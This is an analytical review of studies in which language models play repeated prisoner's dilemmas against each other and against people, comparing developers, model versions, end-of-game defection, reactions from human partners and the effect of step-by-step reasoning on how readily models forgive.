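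Two of those four also fail the usual condition that steady cooperation must earn more points than taking turns at exploitation. Both have R at 3 and S at 0, with T at 6 or 7. When T is 7, players who take turns average 3.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation, so a pair could do best if each player cooperated in only half the rounds.

Affonso compares the models with a human cooperation rate of 37 per cent. That figure is a poor benchmark for ten-round games because it comes from one-shot games, in which players cannot reward or punish each other later.

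### Similar reactions to defection, different reactions to cooperation

The 25 models cooperated 0.3 to 24 per cent of the time right after a partner defected, and 20 of them did so less than 10 per cent of the time. After a partner cooperated, they cooperated 2 to 93 per cent of the time. The developers' models therefore differed mainly in how often they returned cooperation. The low rates after defection do not necessarily mean that the models are unforgiving, because some opponents defected constantly, and a sensible player would keep defecting against those.

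Affonso sorts the models into four main archetypes:

- Strict reciprocators cooperate after more than 60 per cent of cooperative moves and fewer than 10 per cent of defections. All six Anthropic models fall here, along with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4.
- Grudge-holders also return cooperation more than 60 per cent of the time, but forgive fewer than 3 per cent of defections. These are Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.
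- Unconditional defectors rarely cooperate after either move. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash belong to this group.
- Llama 3.3 70B is the only anti-reciprocator, because it cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation.

The supplement adds moderate and weak reciprocators for models in between, such as DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.3.

The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is unreliable. GPT-4.1 forgave 1.5 per cent of defections, which meets the definition of a grudge-holder, yet the study classifies it as a strict reciprocator. Claude Opus 4.6 forgave about eight of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro about five of 181, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

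Affonso likens the grudge-holders to grim trigger, but their cooperation rates are not enough to show that they play that way. A perfect tit-for-tat player would also be labelled a grudge-holder, because it never cooperates right after a defection. A high rate of cooperation after the opponent cooperates doesn't rule out grim trigger either. Most of the 13 fixed strategies never defect first, so a pure grim trigger player would still cooperate after roughly 80 per cent of the strategies' cooperative moves.

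### Punishing for one round or for good

Pal and colleagues came closer to drawing the distinction by asking models directly what they would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and neutral labels, did not state the number of rounds, and asked each question 50 times. All five models always chose to cooperate after mutual cooperation. The table shows what they chose after a one-sided defection.

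| Model | Cooperated after the partner alone defected | Cooperated after defecting on a cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |

Four of the five models never forgave a defection immediately, but they differed in how long they would punish it. If a partner defected once and then went back to cooperating, Claude would defect for one round, GPT-5 for about two rounds on average, and GPT-4o for the rest of the game, as GPT-4 did in 2023.

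However, each question was asked in isolation, and the prompt showed only the previous round. If a model had just defected against a cooperator, the prompt didn't indicate whether it was retaliating for an earlier defection or had defected first. It might respond differently if given the full history.

Llama was a generous reciprocator in these questions, but in Affonso's games the same model cooperated after only 14 per cent of its partners' cooperative moves. The choice of test can matter a great deal, so it is hard to treat either result as the model's general behaviour.

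### Changes from one version to the next

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative over successive versions. The Mini models' cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o to 38.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5. The Nano models' rate fell from 15.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.

Defection rises from 50 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 94 per cent with GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double, and cooperation falls to about an eighth of its earlier rate. Affonso wrongly writes that a firm making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times more often. His headline 33-fold figure is the decline in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, a model from a smaller class.

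The larger OpenAI models don't follow this trend. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent, close to GPT-4o Mini's rate. Cooperation also rose unevenly among Google's models. The Flash models climbed from 8.3 to 28.5 and then 56.8 per cent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7 per cent of the time, down from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two Pro models don't overlap, so the drop is probably real.

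Larger models seem to cooperate more than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-4.1 cooperated more than its Mini version, which cooperated more than the Nano. *LLMs play prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models with more parameters tended to defect less than others in the same series, based on about 10,000 games among more than 100 models. But Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at almost the same rate in Affonso's tests.

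Comparisons between small and large models in those tests need care, because their opponents differed. Claude Haiku 4.5's partners cooperated in 50 per cent of the rounds it could respond to, and Claude Opus 4.6's in 72 per cent. From round two onwards, Haiku cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds and Opus in 68 per cent. If Haiku had met partners as cooperative as Opus did and responded to them at its usual rates, it would have cooperated in

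0.72 × 68.5% + 0.28 × 5.1% ≈ 51%

of those rounds. This would shrink the gap from about 31 points to 17. The calculation is rough, since some opponents copy the model's own moves and Opus therefore earned part of its partners' cooperation.

The same effect can reverse a ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated slightly more often than GPT-5.4 both after cooperation and after defection, but GPT-5.4 had a higher overall cooperation rate because its partners cooperated more often.

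Affonso calls a model's developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, ahead of its size and generation. The supporting table gives only the average and range for each developer and doesn't compare developer with the other factors. Among the 20 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the developer accounts for a little over a third of the variance in overall cooperation rates. The rest is variation between models from the same company. The rates for OpenAI's eight models alone span 52 percentage points.

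### The last round

In a game with a known ending, the last round shows whether a model cooperates only because it expects something in return. The table gives the models' cooperation rates at the start and end of ten-round games, as reported by Affonso.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
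| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of its 72 games in round nine and in 41 in round ten, the last round. Its cooperation rate had already fallen from 100 per cent, as one would expect of a model that reciprocates when some of its opponents defect, but the approaching end of the game had no visible effect. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, cooperated in more than half of its games in round nine and in none of them in round ten.

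Gemini's play resembles that of the experienced students in Embrey and colleagues' experiment, who cooperated up to a chosen round and then defected. Affonso interprets it as building a reputation in order to exploit it at the end. A simpler explanation is that Gemini may have recognised only in round ten that no retaliation could follow. The wording of its reasoning changed along with its moves, from terms like "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect". GPT-4.1's cooperation fell almost as sharply, so the pattern isn't limited to Google's models.

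Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for Claude, a goal in itself. Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words of reasoning, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. He concedes that the Claude models may cooperate simply because they don't apply backward induction to such choices.

Cooperating to the end was common among models with no particular reputation for fairness. Pal and colleagues had five models play one another for ten rounds. When the models were told that the game would last at least ten rounds, all five always cooperated. When they were told it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 changed its play, defecting in the last round of every game. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama cooperated throughout.

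General progress in reasoning doesn't explain the differences well either. Claude Opus 4.6 is newer than GPT-4.1, which almost always defected in the last round, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated more in that round than Sonnet 4.5 did. Asking Claude which last move earns the most points before letting it play would help show whether it cooperates by preference or because it overlooks that defecting earns more.

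Affonso attributes the differences in cooperation to each company's training, in particular to Anthropic's "constitutional AI", which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. This explanation is plausible, but he had no models that differed only in their training, so he couldn't test it.

### Why the two studies rank the developers differently

In 2025 Payne and Alloui-Cros described OpenAI's models as trusting and Google's as ruthless. A year later, the least cooperative models in Affonso's tests came from OpenAI, and Google's newest small model was among the more cooperative. The results differ mainly because most of the models had changed.

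GPT-4o mini cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash in both studies. Its cooperation rate was 88 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for Gemini, in the tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending, and 50 per cent compared with 29 per cent in Affonso's games. It also forgave more defections in both studies. The order reversed only with later models, with GPT-5 Mini cooperating 6 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 57 per cent.

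Anthropic's small models also changed. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated after at least 40 per cent of defections in the seventh tournament, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so after 5 per cent in Affonso's games. The two models faced different opponents, but the gap is large enough that it probably also reflects a change in the model.

The shared models cooperated much less in 2026 because of the test design. Affonso's games had a known last round, several weren't prisoner's dilemmas, and the small models often played against models that almost always defected, such as GPT-5 Nano.

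The prompts also differed in whether they stated a goal. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models to maximise their total score, while Affonso's standard prompt contained only the rules, the history and the question. Adding a goal can change which developers' models are the most forgiving. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o began to defect almost constantly. GPT-5 and Llama kept cooperating under some conditions, so Claude went from one of the most forgiving models to one of the least. The effect must depend on the rest of the prompt, though, because the models in the 2025 tournaments were given a similar goal and still cooperated in most rounds of the longer matches.

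### Models released since

*CoopEval*, a later benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate of 95.7 per cent in matches that rarely lasted beyond one round therefore seems to reflect an older generation of models rather than a general tendency of OpenAI's models to cooperate.

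In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), nine models played a prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar their partner was to them. Six moved steadily from full defection at 0 per cent similarity to full cooperation at 100 per cent. A model the study calls only "GPT" defected at every level. Anthropic's Claude model cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels.

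Repeated games with the newest models are harder to find. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026) uses ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and repeats each condition 30 times, but it tests DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its fixed opponents are tit-for-tat, a random player, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. A clean test of whether models return to cooperation needs an opponent that defects once and then cooperates in every later round, and none of these does.

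*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 in a collective-risk dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In this group game, players must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. A player can't punish only the defector, because withholding a contribution hurts the whole group.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) compared Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven settings where one model could help or harm another. Claude showed the most consideration, for example by supporting a model that expressed distress, and Kimi K3 came second. Claude and Gemini were also more considerate towards models of their own family. Claude's overall result fits the high cooperation rates of Anthropic's models in Affonso's games, but a model that is kind to another in distress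 may not forgive one that has just defected.

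## What happens when people play against a language model?

In the main experiment on this question, people cooperated with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about half the time when they couldn't talk to it, and about 85 per cent of the time when they could. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. The model often punished until the game ended, but it may have done so mainly because its partner kept defecting. In several other experiments, people cooperated less with a partner they believed was a machine.

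### One chat is enough

Anwar and Georgalos ran the experiment with 234 participants, who each played seven indefinite games with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. Three groups played GPT-5.2, which began each game with no memory of earlier ones. The first group couldn't chat with the model, the second had three minutes to chat before each game, and the third had two minutes before every round. A fourth group also chatted before every round, but with another participant. The three groups that played GPT-5.2 knew that it was an AI chatbot, whereas the 195 people who played GPT-4 in Akata and colleagues' study knew only that it might be one.

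The table shows how often the participants themselves cooperated.

| Partner and chat | All rounds | First rounds | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 48.9% | 57.7% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the game | 84.1% | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 84.7% | 88.9% | 82.9% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 76.3% | 82.8% | 80.0% |

Joint cooperation requires the participant to cooperate, so its rate was at most 49 per cent without chat and at most 85 per cent with it.

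A single chat raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and chatting before every round added less than one more. The extra chats seem to matter more when people play each other, adding 11 points in a 2024 experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, whose design Anwar and Georgalos adopted. The difference is probably because GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten in every group, so later chats had little room to improve cooperation.

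Anwar and Georgalos conclude that the first chat helped so much because it let the two players agree to cooperate. But it also let GPT-5.2 warn participants what would happen if they didn't. Before the game, the model promised to cooperate in 97.5 per cent of its chats and threatened to punish defection in 95.5 per cent.

Without chat, an estimated 40 per cent of participants always defected, which is a poor strategy against a partner that plays tit-for-tat. Always defecting earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later round. With an average of four later rounds, the expected total is 105 points, compared with 150 for always cooperating. At 8 pence a point, the difference was £3.60 if that game was chosen for payment. Once people could chat, constant defection almost disappeared. They may have felt bound by an agreement, or simply learned that the model would retaliate. An experiment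 in which GPT-5.2 announces its strategy but participants can't reply would help separate these explanations.

The estimated strategies also depended on the partner. Among people who chatted before every round, 40 per cent of those facing GPT-5.2 always cooperated, compared with 15 per cent of those facing another person. Tit-for-tat accounted for 40 per cent of the people with human partners and none of those with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, which makes always cooperating hard to tell apart from tit-for-tat, so the difference is only weak evidence that people were more forgiving towards the model.

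### How long GPT-5.2 punished

Without chat, GPT-5.2 was the first to defect in only 0.4 per cent of breakdowns in cooperation. After a participant defected, it punished for 2.4 rounds on average, and in 59 to 66 per cent of cases it was still punishing when the game ended. Anwar and Georgalos report that it punished for longer than people did, and they see this as consistent with GPT-4's unforgiving play. Yet they also estimate that tit-for-tat describes 90 per cent of GPT-5.2's play without chat, and tit-for-tat stops punishing one round after its partner cooperates.

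Both results can be true if participants kept defecting. The table shows how tit-for-tat and grim trigger would respond to two possible participants in a five-round game.

| Participant | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| C, D, D, D, D | C, C, D, D, D | C, C, D, D, D |
| C, D, C, C, C | C, C, D, C, C | C, C, D, D, D |

Both strategies punish the first participant for the last three rounds of the game. Only the partner's moves against the second participant, who goes back to cooperating, show which strategy it is using. Without chat, many participants must have resembled the first, since always defect and grim trigger were the two most common human strategies. A participant playing grim trigger who defected once by mistake would see the model retaliate, and would then defect for the rest of the game.

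The games were also short, averaging just over four rounds. The 234 participants made 7,020 choices, or 30 each across seven games. If the model began to punish in the last round, that single defection counts as punishment to the end of the game, although the model might have cooperated had the game continued.

A rough calculation shows what a perfect tit-for-tat player would have done in such games. Suppose that in each round in which the model punishes, the participant defects with probability q. Out of every 30 rounds, seven were the last of their game and 23 led to another. The punishment continues only if another round follows and the participant has just defected, so its average length is

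1 / (1 − 23q/30).

This equals 2.4 rounds when q is about 0.76. Each punishing round has a 7 in 30 chance of being the last of the game, so 2.4 × 7/30, or 56 per cent, of punishments would run to the end, slightly below the reported 59 to 66 per cent. A player that bears no grudge could therefore come close to GPT-5.2's figures if its partners defected in about three-quarters of the rounds in which it punished them. That rate is plausible, given how many participants always defected.

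GPT-5.2's record also rules out pure grim trigger, since it stopped punishing before the game ended in 34 to 41 per cent of cases.

The comparison with people is weak for two reasons. GPT-5.2 hardly ever defected first, so people without chat had few first defections to punish, and their average is based on a handful of cases. The length of a punishment also depends on the partner. A person has a reason to stop punishing a partner who soon cooperates again, but a model has no such reason if its partner keeps defecting.

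### What would reveal a grudge?

To find out whether GPT-5.2 held grudges, researchers would have to look at the rounds right after it had defected and the participant had cooperated. If it nearly always cooperated in those rounds, as tit-for-tat does, its long punishments were replies to continued defection, but if it rarely did, it was holding a grudge. Anwar and Georgalos have made their replication material public, so anyone could check this without a new experiment. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate might well lie between these extremes, since GPT-5 chose to cooperate 54 per cent of the time when Pal and colleagues asked it about this situation in isolation.

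In the strategy estimates, tit-for-tat can come out ahead of grim trigger only through games in which participants returned to cooperation. Tit-for-tat's 90 per cent share suggests that GPT-5.2 usually returned to cooperation when they did. But there may have been few such games, in which case the estimate is much less certain than it looks.

A cleaner test would use scripted partners that defect for one, two or three rounds and then cooperate in every round after that. The games would need a guaranteed minimum length so that they didn't end partway through a punishment. Varying the number of defections would also show whether the model takes longer to return to cooperation after more of them.

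GPT-5.2 may have been less forgiving in the group that could chat only once. There, grim trigger described 43 per cent of its play and tit-for-tat 47 per cent. In the group that chatted before every round, tit-for-tat described 64 per cent and grim trigger had no sizeable share. Anwar and Georgalos attribute these differences to the participants' behaviour, not to a change in the model.

However, the model's messages changed as well. It announced permanent punishment in 17 per cent of chats held before a game, but in only 1.6 per cent of chats held before every round. Tit-for-tat announcements stayed at 51 per cent, so the drop isn't just because the model stopped restating its plans in later rounds. GPT-5.2 seems to have chosen a harsher rule more often when it had to set out a plan for the whole game at once. The 17 per cent is probably an underestimate, because the program that sorted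 the messages missed six of 18 announcements of permanent punishment in a validation sample.

### Promises and threats

Anwar and Georgalos write that participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. However, their figures on threats mostly describe the model. In the group that chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, they found 108 threats made right after the other player had defected, and the speaker then defected in half of these cases. This count includes messages from both sides, and GPT-5.2 made about 544 of the group's 558 threats, while participants made only about 14.

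People made only 14 threats, so at least 94 of the 108 must have come from GPT-5.2. Even if all 14 human threats were among the 108, and every one of those people then cooperated, the model would still have cooperated in 40 of the other 94 cases. GPT-5.2 therefore forgave immediately at least 43 per cent of the time in this situation, whereas tit-for-tat never would have. The threats may still have been sincere, since a player can forgive one defection and threaten to punish the next.

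GPT-5.2 also often offered its partner a way to repair cooperation. About 19 per cent of its messages in this group did so, compared with 2.5 per cent of participants' messages. A typical offer was to defect in the current round but cooperate in the next if the partner cooperated now. A player that intends to punish forever has no reason to make such an offer.

The evidence on promises has the same problem, because GPT-5.2 made about 842 of the 1,072 promises in that group. The conversations between two people show human promises more clearly. Participants there cooperated after 85 per cent of their 421 promises, which is too low to call "almost always". When they had made no promise, they cooperated only a little less often, about 78 per cent of the time.

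People also talked differently to the model. When they could chat before every round, 14 per cent of their messages to GPT-5.2 discussed the payoffs, compared with 5.5 per cent of messages to another person. They discussed whether a player could be trusted to keep a promise in 12 per cent of messages to the model and 2.3 per cent of messages to a person. They may have been more calculating because they were facing a machine, or they may have been matching the style of GPT-5.2, which wrote long messages full of strategy.

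### The machine penalty

People often cooperate less with machines than with other people, a difference psychologists call the machine penalty. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2021 study by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. The penalty therefore doesn't seem to arise because people expect machines to defect.

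Much of the evidence comes from single-round games, in which an exploited cooperator has no chance to retaliate. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports an online experiment with 3,552 people. They cooperated less when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision, but not when they were unsure whether a person or the model was deciding.

In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 people play one-shot games with a chat beforehand. The researchers gave the language model one of three characters: a cooperative one meant to help its partner, a selfish one meant to consider only its own payoff, and a fair one meant to consider both players but put itself slightly first. When participants knew they were facing a machine, they cooperated about as often with the fair version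 as with another person, and less often with the other two. The cooperative version nearly always cooperated, but participants rated it as less intelligent than a human partner and disagreed about whether people would reward its kindness or exploit it.

Yet some of the penalty remained even with the fair version. Participants agreed to cooperate with it in 87.5 per cent of conversations, significantly more often than two people did with each other. But they broke these agreements more often than those they made with people, seemingly because they felt less bound by a promise to a machine. The two effects roughly cancelled out in the average cooperation rate.

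*People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models* (Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, 2025) found that people cooperated less with language models than with humans, even in a repeated game, where exploiting a partner can reduce a player's own payoff. In that game, 100 people played 30 rounds each against a person, a simple program and a GPT model. Another 192 people played a one-shot game. Across the two experiments, cooperation with language models was about 10 to 15 percentage points lower than with humans. In the one-shot game, chat increased cooperation equally with both kinds of partner, so it didn't close the gap.

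If people cooperate at different rates with a person and with a GPT model, part of the gap could be a response to the partner's moves, since the two may play differently. Jiang, Wang and Hui (2025) reduced this problem by changing only what participants were told about their partner. Their 30 participants played 50 rounds against each of three partners, described as a human, an AI following fixed rules and a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo. People cooperated 54.0 per cent of the time with the supposed human, 47.5 per cent with the supposed rule-based AI and 47.7 per cent with the partner described as a language model.

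The overall difference of about six points is statistically significant, but men and women behaved differently. Men cooperated 16 points less with the supposed rule-based AI than with the supposed human. Judging from the published averages, women cooperated about 3 points more with the supposed AI. There were only 15 men and 15 women, so this pattern needs to be tested in a larger study before it is used to support a theory.

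Jiang and colleagues also measured how readily people returned to mutual cooperation after it broke down, by counting the cooperative moves a partner made before both sides cooperated again. Participants accepted these attempts at repair significantly more readily from a partner labeled as human. The machine penalty may therefore affect forgiveness as well as the overall cooperation rate.

Anwar and Georgalos provide the main evidence against the penalty in repeated play. Among people who chatted before every round, cooperation was 8.4 points higher with GPT-5.2 than with another person. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and in the last three games it shrank to 3 points, which could easily be chance. (Orland, Takemoto and Külpmann have also studied repeated games with a language model as the partner, in *Playing Prisoner's Dilemma Games with a Large Language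 Model*, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026. Anwar and Georgalos cite this work without discussing its results.)

This finding doesn't necessarily contradict Jiang and colleagues' finding. They changed the label but kept the same model, whereas in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment the partner's behaviour changed along with the label. GPT-5.2 was unusually dependable and rarely defected first. People could be somewhat biased against machines and still cooperate more with a machine that treats them better than other people do. The gap in cooperation was already about 6 points in the first round of a game, before the partner had moved. But the two players had chatted by then, and in later games participants also knew how earlier partners had behaved.

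Anwar and Georgalos also suggest that a machine penalty exists without chat and disappears with it. They can't show this, because none of their groups had people play each other without chat. The nearest comparison is Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, where people without chat cooperated with each other only 26 per cent of the time. This is far below the 49 per cent with GPT-5.2, whereas a machine penalty would make it higher. But Dvorak and Fehrler's game was less favourable to cooperation, because players saw a wrong signal of their partner's move 10 per cent of the time, which raised the break-even belief from 0.27 to 0.40.

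One version of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, is a better match. Its break-even belief is also 0.27, and its players saw each other's moves without error. They cooperated in 59 per cent of all rounds, 10 percentage points more than participants did with GPT-5.2. However, the players in the 2011 experiment had much more practice, so the comparison can't show whether people without chat cooperated less because GPT-5.2 was a machine.

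## Does reasoning before each move make models less forgiving?

Reasoning before each move makes some models defect far more often but barely changes others. It is harder to say whether it also makes them less forgiving, because most experiments report how often a model cooperates but not what it does after its partner stops defecting. The large commercial reasoning models of 2026 mostly play something close to tit-for-tat, in that they punish defection but don't seem to keep defecting permanently.

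### A human experiment repeated with two generations of models

In *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations*, de Melo, Terada and Santos (2021) had 711 people play 20 rounds against a computer script with an animated face. Before the game, each participant learned that the partner's reputation was positive, negative or unknown. The script then played either a generous strategy, which rewarded cooperation and punished defection only mildly, or an extortionate one, which defected often but cooperated just enough to keep the participant cooperating. The face also followed one of three patterns. The cooperative face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant, the competitive face did the reverse, and the neutral face never changed.

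In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same game, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. The prompt described it as a choice between investing in a green project and a blue one. The three older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) answered without extended reasoning and played 39 games in each of the 18 conditions. The three newer ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) reasoned before each move and played ten games per condition.

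The newer models cooperated in 91.2 per cent of rounds with generous partners and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. For the older models, the study reports 74.4 and 33.4 per cent. The second figure looks like a copying error, because it and its standard error are identical to those for partners with a negative reputation. The study's other averages imply a true value between 20 and 26 per cent. These averages include the human participants, so they don't describe the older models alone.

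The results for individual players are more useful. The table shows the share of variation in cooperation that each factor explains, after excluding what the other factors explain (partial eta squared, from 0 to 1).

| Player | Reputation | Partner's strategy | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.016 | 0.183 | 0.015 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.166 | 0.957 | 0.012 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.385 | 0.954 | 0.009 |
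| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.142 | 0.318 | 0.114 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.238 | 0.863 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o | 0.660 | 0.717 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.248 | 0.685 | 0.011 |

De Melo and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to give more weight to the partner's strategy, but when the models are compared individually, this holds only for Gemini. Claude's figure was already near the maximum, and GPT's fell slightly. GPT changed more in its response to reputation, which affected GPT-5.2 much less than GPT-4o. People's figures are low partly because people differ so much, which reduces the share of the variation that any one factor can explain.

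De Melo and colleagues also looked for the simple strategy that best fitted each newer model. When the partner had a positive or unknown reputation, all three models played tit-for-tat against extortionate partners and almost always cooperated with generous ones, except that GPT-5.2 came closest to grim trigger in one condition. A bad reputation made Claude and Gemini mostly defect against extortionate partners. Claude also defected at first against generous partners with a bad reputation, but quickly switched to cooperation.

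The models differed most in the last round. This table gives the percentage of players who cooperated with a generous partner in round 20, combining the three facial expressions.

| Partner's reputation | People | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 57 | 100 | 84 | 98 | 100 | 87 | 0 |
| Unknown | 53 | 100 | 71 | 98 | 100 | 67 | 0 |
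| Negative | 47 | 100 | 65 | 19 | 100 | 30 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 defected in all 90 of these games, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90. GPT-5.2's defections are very unlikely to be retaliation, since it often expected its partner to cooperate in that round. Both models reason at length, so reasoning alone doesn't determine how a model plays at the end of a game.

### The same model with and without reasoning

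De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the two generations also differ in size, training data and safety training. The newer models also had to explain every move, while the older ones did so only in a separate set of games. Comparing one model with and without reasoning avoids most of these problems.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports the largest effect. In its experiments, copies of the same model played each other for 50 rounds. When asked only for a move, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated every time. When asked to think step by step, Llama-3-70B defected almost every time, and cooperation fell to roughly 22 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B and 15 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B.

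Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a prompt that named the prisoner's dilemma and stated that mutual defection is its equilibrium. Removing that statement made little difference when the models answered directly, but they didn't test this with step-by-step reasoning, where a model has more opportunity to act on the hint.

In *The Memory Curse* (2026), by contrast, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B often cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, with or without written reasoning. The study prompted them to maximise their long-run payoff, which may have steered their reasoning away from the payoff in a single round. But in the Traveler's Dilemma, where players gain by slightly undercutting each other's claims, reasoning cut the Qwen model's cooperation from 85 to 8 per cent.

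Other comparisons are just as mixed. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less in economic games and did less to enforce norms of cooperation, so a model can become both more selfish and less punitive. In Affonso's tests, switching on extended reasoning hardly changed how much Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated more than its standard model V3.

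### Calculating one round at a time

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested whether models adjust to different kinds of partner. They used three small reasoning models and two small instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, though they still wrote up to 100 words of reasoning before each choice. Each model played 50 games against each of four partners, two generous and two extortionate. Each game lasted 30 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

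The study uses two measures. "Regime discrimination" is the model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. The "conditional cooperation drop" is the model's chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation minus its chance after only the partner defected, or CC minus CD in the notation used earlier. The last three rows of the table give both measures for textbook strategies, calculated from the partners' published probabilities of cooperating.

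| Player | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B (instruction-tuned) | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (instruction-tuned) | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Tit-for-tat | +0.89 | +1 |
| Grim trigger | +0.97 | +1 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 |

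After a betrayal, Qwen and DeepSeek retaliated, while Llama became more cooperative. Jung and colleagues therefore describe reasoning models as responsive and instruction-tuned models as passive. Olmo is an exception, since it is a reasoning model but responded even less than Gemma did.

These scores also can't show whether a model returns to cooperation, since tit-for-tat and grim trigger score almost the same on both measures.

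A high score doesn't necessarily mean good play either. The stronger extortionate partner never cooperates right after the player defects, so a player who keeps defecting earns about 1 point a round, while one who always cooperates earns about 1.9. Retaliation would therefore have lowered Llama's score as well as the partner's, even though Llama's passivity looks weak and lets the partner earn about 3.7 points a round.

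The reasoning models' more obvious mistake was with generous partners. Jung and colleagues report that Qwen often calculated the value of a single round before defecting. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns

5p + 1(1 − p) = 4p + 1,

which is larger for every value of p. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats p as fixed, when the partner's next move depends on what Qwen does now. Against the two generous partners, constant defection earns only about 1.6 or 2.2 points a round in the long run, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

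To see whether the models could look further ahead, the researchers reminded two of them, Qwen and Llama, that maximising the payoff in one round may not produce the highest total. Qwen's regime discrimination rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous partners. Its drop in cooperation after a betrayal only went from 0.93 to 0.91, so it was hardly any more forgiving right after a defection. Llama did not get better at telling its partners apart.

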